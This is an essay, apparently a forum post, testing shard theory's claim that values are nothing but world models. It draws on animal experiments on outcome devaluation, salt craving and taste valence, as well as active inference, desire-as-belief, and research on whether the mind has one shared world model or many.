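*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*

Here *ψ* (psi) is a list of predictions about what action *a* will bring in situation *s*, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each thing predicted. The dot means multiplying each prediction by its weight and adding up the results. For the child, let the list contain sweetness and approval. She expects licking the juice to bring sweetness with probability 0.9 and approval with probability 0.1. Saying "thank you" and leaving the juice alone brings no sweetness, but probably some approval.

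| Action | Sweetness | Approval | Value when the weights are 1 and 0.5 | Value when the weights are −1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lick the juice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.85 |
| Say "thank you" and leave it | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At first she likes sweetness, so licking is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and she licks. Then she falls ill after licking the juice, and the weight on sweetness drops to −1. Licking is now worth −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, so she leaves the juice alone, even though she still expects it to taste sweet 9 times out of 10.

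The change also affects earlier steps. In longer tasks each prediction is a total over the future, with later events counting for less. If the juice is behind her and a delay of one step takes off a tenth, the predictions for turning round and then licking are 0.81 and 0.09. With the new weights, the value of turning round falls from 0.855 to −0.765. A child with only a cached value would have to turn round and be disappointed before she adjusted it. The predictions aren't completely separate from the weights, though, because they assume that she will lick the juice once she has turned round, and she won't if she no longer likes it.

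The formula doesn't prove that brains work this way, and it allows another explanation of the same behaviour. Perhaps the child still likes sweetness but now expects the juice to make her ill. If the weight on sweetness goes back to 1, and illness is added with a probability of 0.8 and a weight of −2.25, licking is worth 0.95 − 1.8, which is −0.85 again. This time only her predictions have changed. She would refuse the juice in both cases, so an experiment needs more than her refusal to tell them apart.

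### Rats that go off their food

The usual way to change how much an animal values something is *outcome devaluation*. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. Then, with the lever removed, they let the rats eat one of the foods and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When they returned the lever, it no longer delivered food. Rats that had come to dislike the food they once earned with the lever pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike the other food.

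Pressing the lever had never given these rats food they disliked, so they couldn't have learned from experience not to press it. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever delivered this food and that they now disliked it.

Adams found a limit to this in a follow-up the next year. After 100 rewarded presses, rats still adjusted to the food's new value, but after 500 they kept pressing for food they disliked. The pull to press in well-practised rats no longer depended on how good the outcome was, which is hard to explain if the pull comes entirely from predicting the outcome.

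Sotala could say that the less practised rats had changed their predictions and now expected the food to make them ill. That is the second explanation of the child's behaviour, and Adams and Dickinson's experiment doesn't rule it out. Other work suggests that predictions aren't all that changes. Rats that have been ill after a sweet drink gape when they taste it again, as they do at something bitter. Rats that got an electric shock after the drink avoid it but don't gape. Both groups have learned that something bad follows the drink, but only illness seems to make the taste itself unpleasant.

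The psychologist Martin Seligman described how he got sick one night after eating sauce béarnaise and couldn't stand the sauce afterwards, even though he knew that stomach flu had made him sick. He no longer predicted that the sauce would make him ill, but he still didn't want it. This is only an anecdote, though many people have similar ones.

### A cue for disgusting salt

Making an animal ill changes how much it values a food, but it also gives the animal something new to learn. Robinson and Berridge (2013) avoided this problem in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* by changing the rats' bodily state instead.

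Researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A different lever was followed by sugar water, and another by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They went up to the sugar lever and nibbled it.

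One night Robinson and Berridge gave the rats two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. They pushed it down over ten times as much as on any day before. The sugar lever became no more attractive, and the rats still ignored the lever that had never been paired with a liquid. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt solution in the meantime.

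The lever had always signaled a very salty taste, and nothing had happened to make the rats predict anything else.

The experiment is even stronger evidence against the suggestion that the child's memory also models how good the juice tasted. The rats remembered this salt only as disgusting. If that disgust had determined what attracted them, they would have stayed away. Robinson and Berridge distinguish a memory of the *sensation* of saltiness from a memory of how good or bad it had been, and they conclude that the rats used the memory of the sensation.

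A defender could answer that the rats predicted they would like the salt this time. There is some evidence that they did. While the salt lever was out, over 80% of them made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good. But even if wanting the salt was a sort of prediction, their memory of the salt didn't contain it. Their brains must have worked it out on the spot from the remembered saltiness and the current state of their bodies.

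Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which the body's state adjusts a cue's learned value:

adjusted value = (*r* + log *κ*) + *γV*

Here *r* is the value the animal learned for the cue, *κ* (kappa) depends on the state of the brain and body, and *γV* is the discounted value of what comes later. When the rat is in the same state as during training, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If we leave out later events and suppose that *r* is −1, a *κ* of about 7.4 adds 2 and brings the value to 1. But a *κ* that raised the value of every cue would also have made the rats like the lever that predicted nothing, and they didn't. So *κ* has to depend on what the cue predicts. A weight on saltiness already does this, since changing it affects only cues that predict salt.

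Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, found a similar pattern with places. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in an adjacent one, on alternate days. When they could later move freely between the compartments with nothing to drink, rats that lacked sodium preferred the salt compartment and the others preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters swapped which rats lacked sodium, the preferences swapped too. The rats used the same knowledge of where the salt was to go there or to stay away, depending on whether they lacked sodium.

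#### When rats don't work it out

Rats don't always manage this. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Steven Byrnes, 2024) compares the salt result with an experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to contradict it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and the chain disconnected. The rats used both equally, although the lever had delivered the drink, unless they had previously had sugar water and pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain around. Those rats pressed the lever more.

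The salt-starved rats acted as if they knew that salt would be good in a state they had never experienced, but the thirsty rats acted as if they had to learn that sugar water is good for thirst.

Byrnes, who thinks that the brain has one world model and separate circuits that assess its contents, suggests that timing explains the difference. The lever had always gone back into the wall after 8 seconds, and the salt had arrived immediately. He proposes that when a taste is about to arrive, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive a signal that salt is coming. The signal is the same whether or not the rat needs salt, but the circuits respond to it according to what the body lacks. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap, and by his account the signal fades over a delay like that.

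A detail of Balleine's early work supports him. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food when they were hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to get at the food. Opening the flap was one step from eating, and the rats adjusted it to their hunger without further experience. The smell of food behind the flap could also explain this, but a later study compared near and distant steps and found that experience in the new state mattered more for the distant ones. Robinson and Berridge have a different explanation, that a distinctive cue like the lever can become attractive in itself, and both explanations could be right.

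The thirsty rats support Sotala less than they first seem to. What they learned about how good sugar water is when you are thirsty evidently stayed with them and affected their choices, so perhaps their memories did contain its worth. But the rats with and without this experience had learned in the same way that the lever delivered sugar water, and they differed in whether that prediction motivated them.

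The salt experiment is also a problem for Pope and Turner. Someone replying to a reader's comment on their post conceded that the result is what you would expect if the genome hard-coded some of the response, and that it counts against a version of the theory that relies only on learning from reward and prediction. No reward had ever followed an approach to the salt lever, so it is hard to see which reinforcement events could have built a shard for approaching it. Robinson and Berridge allow that the sugar lever may have taught the rats that levers can be worth approaching, but that wouldn't explain why they chose the salt lever and ignored the one that signalled nothing.

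### Tasting sweetness without being drawn to it

If predicting sweetness and wanting it are different, it should be possible to remove one and leave the other. In *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018) did something close to this with mice. *Valence* means how good or bad a taste is to the animal, and *identity* means which taste it is.

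Sweet and bitter tastes activate different patches of a mouse's taste cortex, which send signals to different parts of the amygdala. Wang and colleagues made the endings of these pathways in the amygdala sensitive to light. Activating the sweet pathway while mice drank plain water made them lick far more, and activating the bitter pathway made them lick far less. The light could even override the taste of what the mice were drinking. With the bitter pathway active, they licked at a sweetener no more than at a bitter liquid. With the sweet pathway active, they drank a bitter liquid about as readily as water, which the statistics published with the paper confirm.

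The experimenters then silenced the amygdala with drugs. Mice lost most of their preference for sweet liquids and most of their aversion to bitter ones. Small reactions remained, which the paper attributes to brainstem reflexes.

Wang and colleagues trained the mice to report what they were tasting, to find out whether they could still tell with the amygdala silenced. In one task, a mouse had half a second to lick a drop from a middle spout, then had to go left if it was sweet and right if it was bitter or plain. A correct answer earned four seconds of water. In another, a thirsty mouse had to lick when it tasted something bitter and hold back when it tasted something sweet, which is the opposite of what mice normally do. After training, the mice were right over 90% of the time. Silencing the amygdala had no detectable effect on the performance of four mice on the first task or eight on the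 second.

So these mice recognised sweetness but were no longer much attracted to it. They still worked for water, so they hadn't lost interest in everything. Even in a normal mouse, recognising sweetness leads to different actions in different circumstances. It makes the mouse keep licking when it is free to drink, and go left when that earns water.

This is good evidence that recognising a taste and finding it good or bad depend on different parts of the brain, though the groups were small. It bears less directly on the child, because the mice had the sweetener in their mouths, and recognising a taste is different from remembering or predicting one. Wang and colleagues think the amygdala probably also links the value of a taste to cues that predict it, but they didn't test this.

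Identity and valence may also not divide neatly between the cortex and the amygdala. *A bottom-up reward pathway mediated by somatostatin neurons in the medial septum complex underlying appetitive learning*, which concerns a taste pathway outside the usual one, points to separate groups of neurons for pleasant and unpleasant tastes in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay that taste signals reach before the cortex. If pleasant and unpleasant tastes are already separated there, the brain may never have an entirely neutral representation of sweetness. Mice can still recognise sweetness after it has lost most of its appeal to them, so recognition and appeal are separable even if they normally occur together.

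Fruit flies seem to have a similar arrangement. According to *From perception to valence*, activating a fly's sweet-sensing neurons normally makes it eat more, and silencing a certain pair of neurons eliminates this effect. Flies with the pair silenced still preferred sugar to plain agar jelly, which shows that they could tell the two apart but also that they must have kept some of their attraction to sugar. The mouse experiment is more convincing because the mice reported sweetness through an action unrelated to liking it.

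### Changing what a memory favours

Sotala's argument is about memories, and experimenters have changed whether a stored memory attracts or repels an animal. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave some male mice four electric shocks in a chamber and let others spend two hours with a female. They made the neurons that were active during the experience sensitive to light, either in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that stores information about places and situations, or in the amygdala.

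Two days later they put each mouse in a long box and switched on the light whenever the mouse entered one end. Mice whose cells had been labelled during the shocks avoided that end, and mice whose cells had been labelled during the time with a female preferred it. This happened whether the labelled cells were in the hippocampus or the amygdala.

The researchers then tried to reverse the memories. Mice that had originally received shocks spent 12 minutes with two females while the light reactivated the cells from the shocks, and mice that had originally met a female received shocks while the light reactivated the cells from that meeting. Two days later, reactivating hippocampal cells that had made a mouse avoid one end of the box now attracted it there, and reactivating those that had attracted a mouse now made it stay away. Mice that got the light without the new experience showed no such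 change. The effect of the amygdala cells didn't reverse in either group, and Redondo and colleagues suggest that individual amygdala cells are wired to drive either fear or reward.

The change carried over to the shock chamber itself. Mice whose hippocampal memory of the shocks had been reactivated in the company of females froze less there, although they hadn't been back since the shocks. The connection between the hippocampus and the amygdala had also changed. After the new experience, activating the labelled hippocampal cells activated fewer of the amygdala cells from the original experience.

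The experiment shows that the memory of a place doesn't settle whether the place attracts or repels, because the same cells first drove the mouse away and later drew it in. It doesn't quite show that the same prediction can do both, so it is weaker evidence against Sotala than it looks. The mouse may have remembered the same place but come to expect females there instead of shocks. Its predictions would then have changed along with its behaviour, as they do in the child who expects the juice to make her ill. The result is still a problem for premise 3 of Sotala's argument, which counts a network as a shard if it favours or disfavours an action. If the hippocampal cells are the network, the same memory can disfavour approaching a place at first and favour it later.

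Later work mostly agrees that the hippocampus represents what things are. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, says recent evidence favours this view, with other regions determining whether those things are good. In one of the studies it describes, two pleasant stimuli, sugar and female urine, activated separate groups of hippocampal cells in mice. The activity for each stimulus stayed stable even after conditioning reversed whether the mouse liked it. However, the title of a 2022 paper by Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues, *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams*, suggests that good and bad memories may be less mixed together there than the review's account implies.

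### Preferences as expectations

The best reply on Sotala's behalf comes from active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues. It holds that essentially all brains do is reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. They can do this by revising a prediction or by acting to make it come true. On this view, when you raise your arm, your brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the feeling matches the prediction. Perhaps wanting juice likewise consists of expecting to taste it and acting so that you do.

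An agent of this sort chooses between actions by their *expected free energy*, *G*, and prefers the action with the lowest:

*G*(*a*) = −[the sum, over every outcome *o*, of *q*(*o* | *a*) × ln *p*(*o*)] − expected information gain

Here *q*(*o* | *a*) is how likely the agent thinks outcome *o* is if it takes action *a*. The term *p*(*o*) represents the agent's preferences as a prior expectation of *o* that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. In this sense, an agent that likes sweetness expects to taste sweet things.

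We can turn the child's weights into expectations by making *p*(*o*) proportional to exp(*w*(*o*)). If the only outcomes are a sweet taste and no sweet taste, with weights of 1 and 0, then *p*(sweet) is about 0.73 and *p*(not sweet) about 0.27. Ignoring information for now, *G* is 0.41 for licking the juice, which is sweet 90% of the time, and 1.31 for leaving it. She licks it because that has the lower *G*, by 0.9. If illness changes the weight on sweetness to −1, the two expectations swap, and *G* becomes 1.21 for licking the juice and 0.31 for leaving it. Leaving it is then better by 0.9.

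The weights give these same differences directly, since 0.9 × 1 is 0.9 and 0.9 × −1 is −0.9. The differences always match because ln *p*(*o*) is *w*(*o*) minus a constant that is the same for every outcome. This part of the active inference formula therefore uses *w* under a different name.

Calling *p*(*o*) an expectation doesn't make it behave like a prediction. The child now has two numbers for sweetness, a prediction of 0.9 and a *p*(*o*) of 0.73. If the juice turns out not to be sweet, she should lower the 0.9 but not the 0.73, because lowering the 0.73 would make her want sweetness less after every disappointment. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. You change a belief to fit the world, but you try to change the world to fit a desire.

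In some versions of active inference, agents learn their preferences from what they usually experience, and people often grow fond of what they are used to. But the rats had tasted that salt at least 50 times without coming to like it, and they wanted it only when their bodies changed.

The raised arm is a better case for the theory, because there the prediction seems to cause the movement directly. But your brain has to predict a raised arm while your senses indicate that the arm is hanging by your side, and it has to give the senses less weight than usual or it would correct the prediction. A prediction that your brain keeps despite the evidence until you have made it true is very much like an intention.

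The information term can change what the child chooses, so it is more than a new name. Suppose she can have either the usual juice or one that is certain to be sweet, and tasting the juice settles whether it is sweet. The usual juice has an expected information gain of about 0.33, and the certain one has none. That brings *G* down to 0.09 for the usual juice, against 0.31 for the certain one, so she picks the usual juice. With the weights alone, she would pick the certain one. If her weight on sweetness were much higher, at 5, she would pick the certain one by either method. So the theory makes its own predictions about behaviour, but they come from curiosity, and you could add curiosity to the other formula without treating wants as expectations.

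Sotala can call *p*(*o*) part of a world model, and values would then be part of one too. But the child can't use *p*(*o*) to predict what will happen if she licks the juice, as she could with a world model in the ordinary sense.

### Saying how things are and what to do

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in the 1990s that some representations describe the world and direct action at once. She called them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. A hen's food call signals food to her chicks and also brings them to it. A bee's dance indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. The chicks don't need to combine the signal with a separate desire for food, because the call leads to one response, which is usually the right one. Millikan thinks such representations are more basic than beliefs and desires, which an animal has to combine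 before it can act.

Millikan's idea fits the baby's grabbing reflex very well, since a single state of her brain could both register the pouch and move her arm. The reflex contains no neutral report of the pouch that she could use for something else. The idea also suits the thank-you memory. Millikan thought that children learn many social norms in this form, as when a parent says that we don't eat peas with our fingers. The parent is both describing how people behave and telling the child how to behave. "People say thank you when someone gives them something" could work the same way.

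So Sotala could be right that a single state both represents part of the world and pushes towards an action, but the best examples of such states hardly predict anything. The grabbing reflex detects a pouch but doesn't predict the result of grabbing it. The memory that licking leads to sweetness does predict something, and the child can therefore use it either to seek out the juice or to avoid it. The more uses a state has, the less sense it makes to say that it favours one action by its nature.

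#### Wanting as believing something good

Besides expecting the juice to be sweet, the child may believe that drinking it would be good, and wanting to drink it might just be having that belief. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that wanting can't be a belief of this kind in an agent who obeys standard decision theory.

Let *A* be the proposition that she drinks the juice and *G* the proposition that drinking it is good. Suppose that how much she wants *A* always equals her confidence in *G*. In the decision theory Lewis used, how much she wants *A* is how good she expects things to be if *A* is true, so learning *A* doesn't change it. Learning *A* therefore can't change her confidence in *G* either, and this must remain true whatever else she learns.

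An ordinary piece of news can break this equality. Suppose she is 50% confident in each of *A* and *G* and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Then someone she trusts tells her that at least one of the two propositions is true. That leaves three combinations, each with a probability of 1/3. Her confidence in *G* is now 2/3, but it would fall to 1/2 if she then learned *A*.

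Huw Price answered that how much you want *A* should equal your confidence in *G* on the condition that *A* is true. In the example, this is 1/2 both before and after the news, so Lewis's argument no longer works. Price's version also seems to fit the child better, since she wants the juice if she expects it to be good when she drinks it. It also makes wanting a conditional prediction, which is what Sotala needs.

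But Price's version still has weights in it. It amounts to

value of *A* = (probability of *G*, given *A*) × 1 + (probability of not-*G*, given *A*) × 0

so goodness has a weight of 1 and its absence a weight of 0. It makes the weights the same for everyone, but it doesn't do without them. Someone who believed that drinking the juice was good and didn't care would have other weights. A reader of the 2022 post made a related point when they remarked that philosophers would call shard theory's values *desires*, because you can believe that something is good without being motivated to bring it about.

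Lewis's argument shouldn't carry too much weight against Sotala, because it concerns perfectly consistent agents and children aren't perfectly consistent. The rats gnawing at the salt lever are a more serious problem for him.

### What is left of "nothing but"

One reading of "nothing but" is that being a world model is the same thing as being a shard. That reading fails because the rats went from avoiding salt to seeking it with no change in what they expected to taste. The claim that shards are made only of small world models also fails, unless whatever sets the weights counts as a world model, and the only argument for counting it as one was to call the weights expectations.

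For a reflex or a drilled routine, a shard and a representation could still be the same object with two functions. The memory that juice tastes sweet is, in Sotala's cautious wording, an important component of a shard, and that is about right. The other components include whatever makes sweetness worth having at the moment. If children are like the salt-starved rats, innate circuits supply some of that, but Pope and Turner's definition doesn't count innate circuits as part of a shard.

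## One shared world model or many private ones

Even if something other than a world model makes sweetness attractive to the child, Sotala could be right that the child's shards don't share information.

At one extreme, she has a single world model that every shard uses, like the baby in Pope and Turner's story. At the other, each shard has its own model, which contains only what she learned while that shard was active and which no other shard can use. In between, the models overlap, and each shard can use some of what the others contain, but not always or easily. Turner's guess that shards lack private world models fits a single model and much of the range in between. Sotala's question about parts with "private (or at least not completely shared) world models" also covers much of that range, so the two may disagree less than they seem to.

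To see how the positions differ, suppose the child's grandmother used to keep the juice in the kitchen. While teaching the child to say "thank you", she mentions that the juice is now in the garage. A week later, the child is thirsty.

| Position | Where the thirsty child looks | What she answers if asked during a lesson in manners |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | The garage | The garage |
| Sealed models | The kitchen | The garage |
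| Overlapping models | The garage if something reminds her of the remark, otherwise the kitchen | The garage |

If she had simply forgotten the remark, she would get it wrong in both settings. Knowledge that she can use for one purpose but not for another would be evidence for separate models, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because what we recall from a single store also depends on the setting. You may fail to place a colleague you run into at the swimming pool, even though you have only one model of that colleague. To show that a shard's model is sealed, you would have to show that the person still can't use the knowledge for other purposes after a good reminder.

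### Parts and moods

Sotala's doubts about a shared world model began with Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy. A client in IFS who sincerely says her colleagues are kind might find a part of herself that is certain they will laugh at her if she speaks up. If that part is a shard, it seems to have its own model of her colleagues.

But the method could produce some of this disagreement. Someone who has to speak for her frightened part will naturally leave out whatever doesn't frighten her, though she may still know it, just as a defence lawyer leaves out known evidence for the prosecution.

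Parts that share a world model can also disagree if they give its contents different weights. A commenter on Sotala's work argued that therapy can change how someone evaluates a prediction without changing the prediction itself. Different weights would explain a part that hates the thought of being laughed at, but not one that expects to be laughed at when the rest of the person doesn't.

The clinical evidence for IFS is still thin, and it doesn't settle how the mind stores beliefs. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026) studied 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in a 16-week online group programme, and they call the evidence for its effectiveness preliminary. In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, which tested a version for people who also had drug or alcohol problems, 70%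 of participants completed the programme. Even excellent results would show only that the method helps, because a treatment can work even if the theory behind it is wrong.

Sotala's other argument is that people remember more bad things when they are upset, and that different emotions tend to activate different shards. He therefore found it plausible that shards have somewhat different world models.

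Reasonable evidence suggests that mood affects memory. In *The role of emotional engagement and mood valence in retrieval fluency*, Greenberg and Meiran (2014) showed people sad or happy film clips and told some to engage emotionally and others to stay detached. They then asked for memories opposite in mood to the clip. In two of their three studies, people who had engaged took longer to produce the first such memory and produced fewer overall. A happy film hindered people more than a sad one, perhaps because sad people have a reason to look for happy memories.

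Depression seems to have a similar effect. *Effects of two different emotion-inducing methods on the emotional memory* describes an experiment in which depressed and non-depressed people categorised emotional faces in much the same way. Later, the depressed group recognised more of the negative faces than of the neutral ones, and fewer of the positive ones.

However, people in a bad mood can still recall good memories. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*, a systematic review, covers experiments in which people watched a sad film, recalled positive memories when asked to, and felt better. Mood makes some memories slower and less likely to come to mind, as you would expect if it were a cue for retrieving memories from a shared store. Each mood could also have its own model, but those models would need at least imperfect access to one another.

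### Beliefs that contradict each other

A better argument for separateness comes from *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a 2012 book by the psychotherapist Bruce Ecker and colleagues that Sotala summarised on LessWrong in 2019. On this account, emotional experiences leave people with beliefs that may contradict other things they know. Both can persist for years, because people can know the contrary evidence without applying it to the old belief. To change that belief, the person has to feel that it is true while also being aware of something that contradicts it.

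In the comments, Sotala describes someone who seems to believe that he will always fail. Reminding him of his successes doesn't help, because his underlying belief may be that he must never succeed, since jealous people hurt those who do. His successes don't contradict that belief, so he needs different evidence.

One reader doubted that anyone can have two contradictory beliefs in mind at once. Sotala replied that alternating between them is probably fine, as long as the person is aware of both and notices that they conflict.

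If he is right, the two beliefs can't belong to completely isolated models, because then no exercise could bring them together. A fully shared model doesn't fit well either, because the conflict would presumably have surfaced long before the therapy. On his account, the beliefs must usually be separate but able to be brought together, and bringing them together should change the old one.

The proposed mechanism is *memory reconsolidation*. Recalling a memory is supposed to make it unstable for a while, so that new information can alter it before it stabilizes again. This would let a person revise the old belief itself instead of learning a second belief that competes with it.

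#### How well reconsolidation has replicated

Much of the human evidence comes from experiments on fear. People learn that a picture comes with an electric shock, then see the picture many times without the shock, a procedure called *extinction*. Their fear fades but tends to return. In 2010 Schiller and colleagues reported that a single reminder, 10 minutes before extinction, kept the fear from returning.

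Most later attempts have failed to reproduce this, according to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*. In one experiment with 244 people, the fear returned whether or not they had received the reminder. A registered replication, *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, found no lasting reduction in fear. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) describes a laboratory's failure to replicate one of its own studies. The doubts extend beyond fear. A 2016 paper by Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks, discussed in Discover's *Does Memory Reconsolidation Exist?*, concluded that learning something new after recalling a memory doesn't reliably update the memory through reconsolidation.

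*Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, however, reports three experiments, with 57, 79 and 75 people, in which a reminder before extinction reduced the return of fear, but it attributes the short-term part of the effect to something other than reconsolidation. *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a sympathetic review, argues that success depends on the details of the procedure. For example, the reminder has to come 10 minutes before extinction, not six hours before, and the person has to be surprised by what follows.

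This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If the memory has to become unstable first, and the only sign that it did is that the treatment worked, then no failed treatment counts against the theory.

*Mapping memory at scale* describes trials of propranolol, a drug meant to weaken a fear memory when people take it around the time they recall the memory. The drug looked promising in healthy volunteers, but trials in patients with PTSD have also had conflicting results.

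An experiment on feelings of helplessness comes a little closer to Ecker's method. Forster, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*, gave 60 people anagrams that they mostly had too little time to solve. The next day, everyone did simple sums. One group had enough time throughout, another first failed and then succeeded, and a third kept failing. The second group was meant to recall its helplessness and then have an experience that contradicted it. On the third day, when everyone tried the anagrams again, the groups showed no robust differences in behaviour, self-reports or brain activity. This is only modest evidence against the therapy, because a feeling induced the day before is very different from a belief held since childhood.

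These failures do little to weaken the idea that contradictory beliefs can coexist, and the return of fear after extinction, if anything, supports it. According to *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention*, a study of spider phobia, the dominant explanation is that exposure therapy creates a new memory that competes with the old one. The old fear can return under stress or outside the place of treatment. Forster and colleagues also mention people with spider phobia who, after a reconsolidation treatment, said they were still afraid of spiders but no longer reacted physically to them. Their reported fear and their physical reactions evidently depended on different things.

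But even the dominant explanation is uncertain. *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a review of research on memory traces, says researchers still debate whether extinction adds a second memory or undoes the first. So the evidence that people can learn two conflicting things about spiders is decent, but the evidence that bringing the two together corrects the older one is much weaker.

### One model with many assessors

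Byrnes has one of the more detailed accounts of a shared model, which he presents as his own view, not as settled neuroscience. In his account, the cortex settles on a thought, such as "I'm going to eat candy right now". Hundreds or thousands of small learned circuits, the *thought assessors*, then each predict one thing from it, such as a sweet taste or crying. Together these predictions make up a scorecard, which innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine with information about the state of the body to determine whether the thought is good or bad. A good thought stays and can control behaviour, but the cortex replaces a bad one with another thought.

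Any assessor can use anything in the current thought. In Byrnes's example of kittens shivering in the cold rain, some of his neurons help him recognise the scene and work out what would happen to the kittens. The same neurons make him cry when he imagines it, because the crying assessor has learned that their activity predicts tears. They are part of the general world model, and they also have the kind of effect Sotala attributes to a single memory.

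The assessors are poor examples of private world models, although they are small predictive models and Sotala might be tempted to call them his miniature world models. An assessor produces a single number from a thought that the rest of the brain has put together, so it can't make predictions about kittens on its own.

Byrnes thinks a thought is a pattern of activity across practically the whole cortex, so going to the gym and going to the café are different patterns in the same neurons. You can't think both thoughts at once, just as a screen can't show two films at full size. This would explain why people consider options one after another, even without Shadlen and Shohamy's narrow channel. Sotala associated this alternation with separate memory networks, but it could result from the options sharing the same neurons.

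*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) also describes a shared model. It argues that human values are mainly concepts in a world model that people learn largely through language, and that these concepts have valence as well as associations with one another. Some concepts come to affect behaviour through reward, and others because we copy what people around us do or approve of. Saying "thank you" is a likely example of the second. The concept of politeness would then belong to the same web of associations as juice and sweetness, even if a child learned to act on them in different ways.

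#### From separate knowledge to pooled knowledge

Thane Ruthenis, who is interested in how an agent's many habits could turn into unified goals, offers more support for Sotala's view. In *Value Formation*, an agent starts with separate models. Each of its early heuristics, which are simple learned rules for action, captures only the part of the world it needs. One circuit learns what cats look like and another learns what mice look like, and they don't share any knowledge about animals. But a mouse is less likely to be around when a cat is, so pooling the information improves the agent's predictions, and a shared world model should eventually develop.

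Suppose there is a cat around half the time, and there is a mouse 10% of the time when there is a cat and 50% of the time when there isn't. Before looking for a mouse, a circuit that doesn't use information about cats has a best estimate of 30% every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A circuit that uses information about cats can reduce the error to (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17.

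The benefit of pooling facts depends on how closely they are related. If cats had no effect on mice, pooling facts about the two would gain nothing. Ruthenis says that everything is correlated with everything else, but some correlations are tiny. Knowing whether juice is sweet barely helps the child predict whether adults expect thanks for it, because they also expect thanks for socks. This argument therefore gives her less reason to pool those two facts than to pool what she knows about cats and mice.

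Ruthenis also explains how a shared model could look like many small ones. He imagines a chess heuristic that takes from the world model only the information relevant to the current game. The thank-you memory could likewise use only the facts that someone has given the child something and that an adult is waiting, even though the same model also contains the taste of juice. Sotala says that this memory has no model of what happens when you lick juice, but a shard that never used the shared model's information about licking would behave the same way.

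Ruthenis doesn't think everything ends up in the shared world model. In a reply to a critic, he describes a shard that activates when someone camping in a forest hears crunching sounds at night. The camper feels alarmed without knowing why, because most of the shard's workings are hidden from the rest of the mind. He has to reflect on what happened before he can add "beware of sounds like this" to his world model and use it to choose a quieter campsite or teach it to his children.

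The shard therefore has a sort of private knowledge. Ruthenis doesn't count it as part of the world model because he reserves that term for consciously accessible knowledge in a consistent format. He admits that this definition may be circular. His account is also a toy model, so it shows how a shared world model could form but doesn't establish that one forms in people.

### Combining memories in a new choice

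*Integrating memories to guide decisions* (Shohamy and Daw, 2015) reviews many experiments that directly test whether people can combine things they learned separately. In a typical design, people first learn that a blue square goes with a grey circle and a yellow square with a white circle, with no rewards. They then learn that the grey circle earns money and the white one doesn't. When they later choose between the two squares, they often prefer the blue one, even though neither square has ever earned them anything.

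If people stored the two lessons in memories that could not affect each other, the money would give them no reason to prefer blue. Their preference shows that what they learned in one phase can affect how they use what they learned in another.

People might combine the memories when they choose, going from the blue square to the grey circle and then to the money, or they might have combined them earlier, when the grey circle earned money and reminded them of the blue square. Wimmer and Shohamy found signs of the second process in a 2012 brain-scanning study of a similar task. People's later preference for the unrewarded picture was correlated with activity in the hippocampus while they learned about the rewards, and with reactivation of the memory of that picture when its partner earned money.

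People can't always work out in advance how much they will like something, though. In 2013 Barron and colleagues asked people about foods they had never tried and probably hadn't evaluated before, such as tea jelly and pea mousse. Neurons usually respond less strongly to something they have just responded to. Brain scans that relied on this effect suggested that people recalled tea and jelly separately when they first considered the combination.

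Combining memories in advance is faster but only works for experiences that have something in common, such as the grey circle. Combining them on the spot takes longer but also works for new things. Shohamy and Daw think there is good evidence that people do both. Rest and sleep also seem to help people connect what they have learned, so people may do some of the combining when they aren't choosing or learning anything.

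These results rule out memories that are always sealed off from each other, but they don't show that the brain has a single world model. For tea jelly, the memories of tea and jelly could be as separate as Sotala suggests, as long as a person can use both in one choice. People also prefer the blue square often but not always. If a model made every known fact available to every choice, everyone who remembered both lessons and wanted the money would prefer the blue square.

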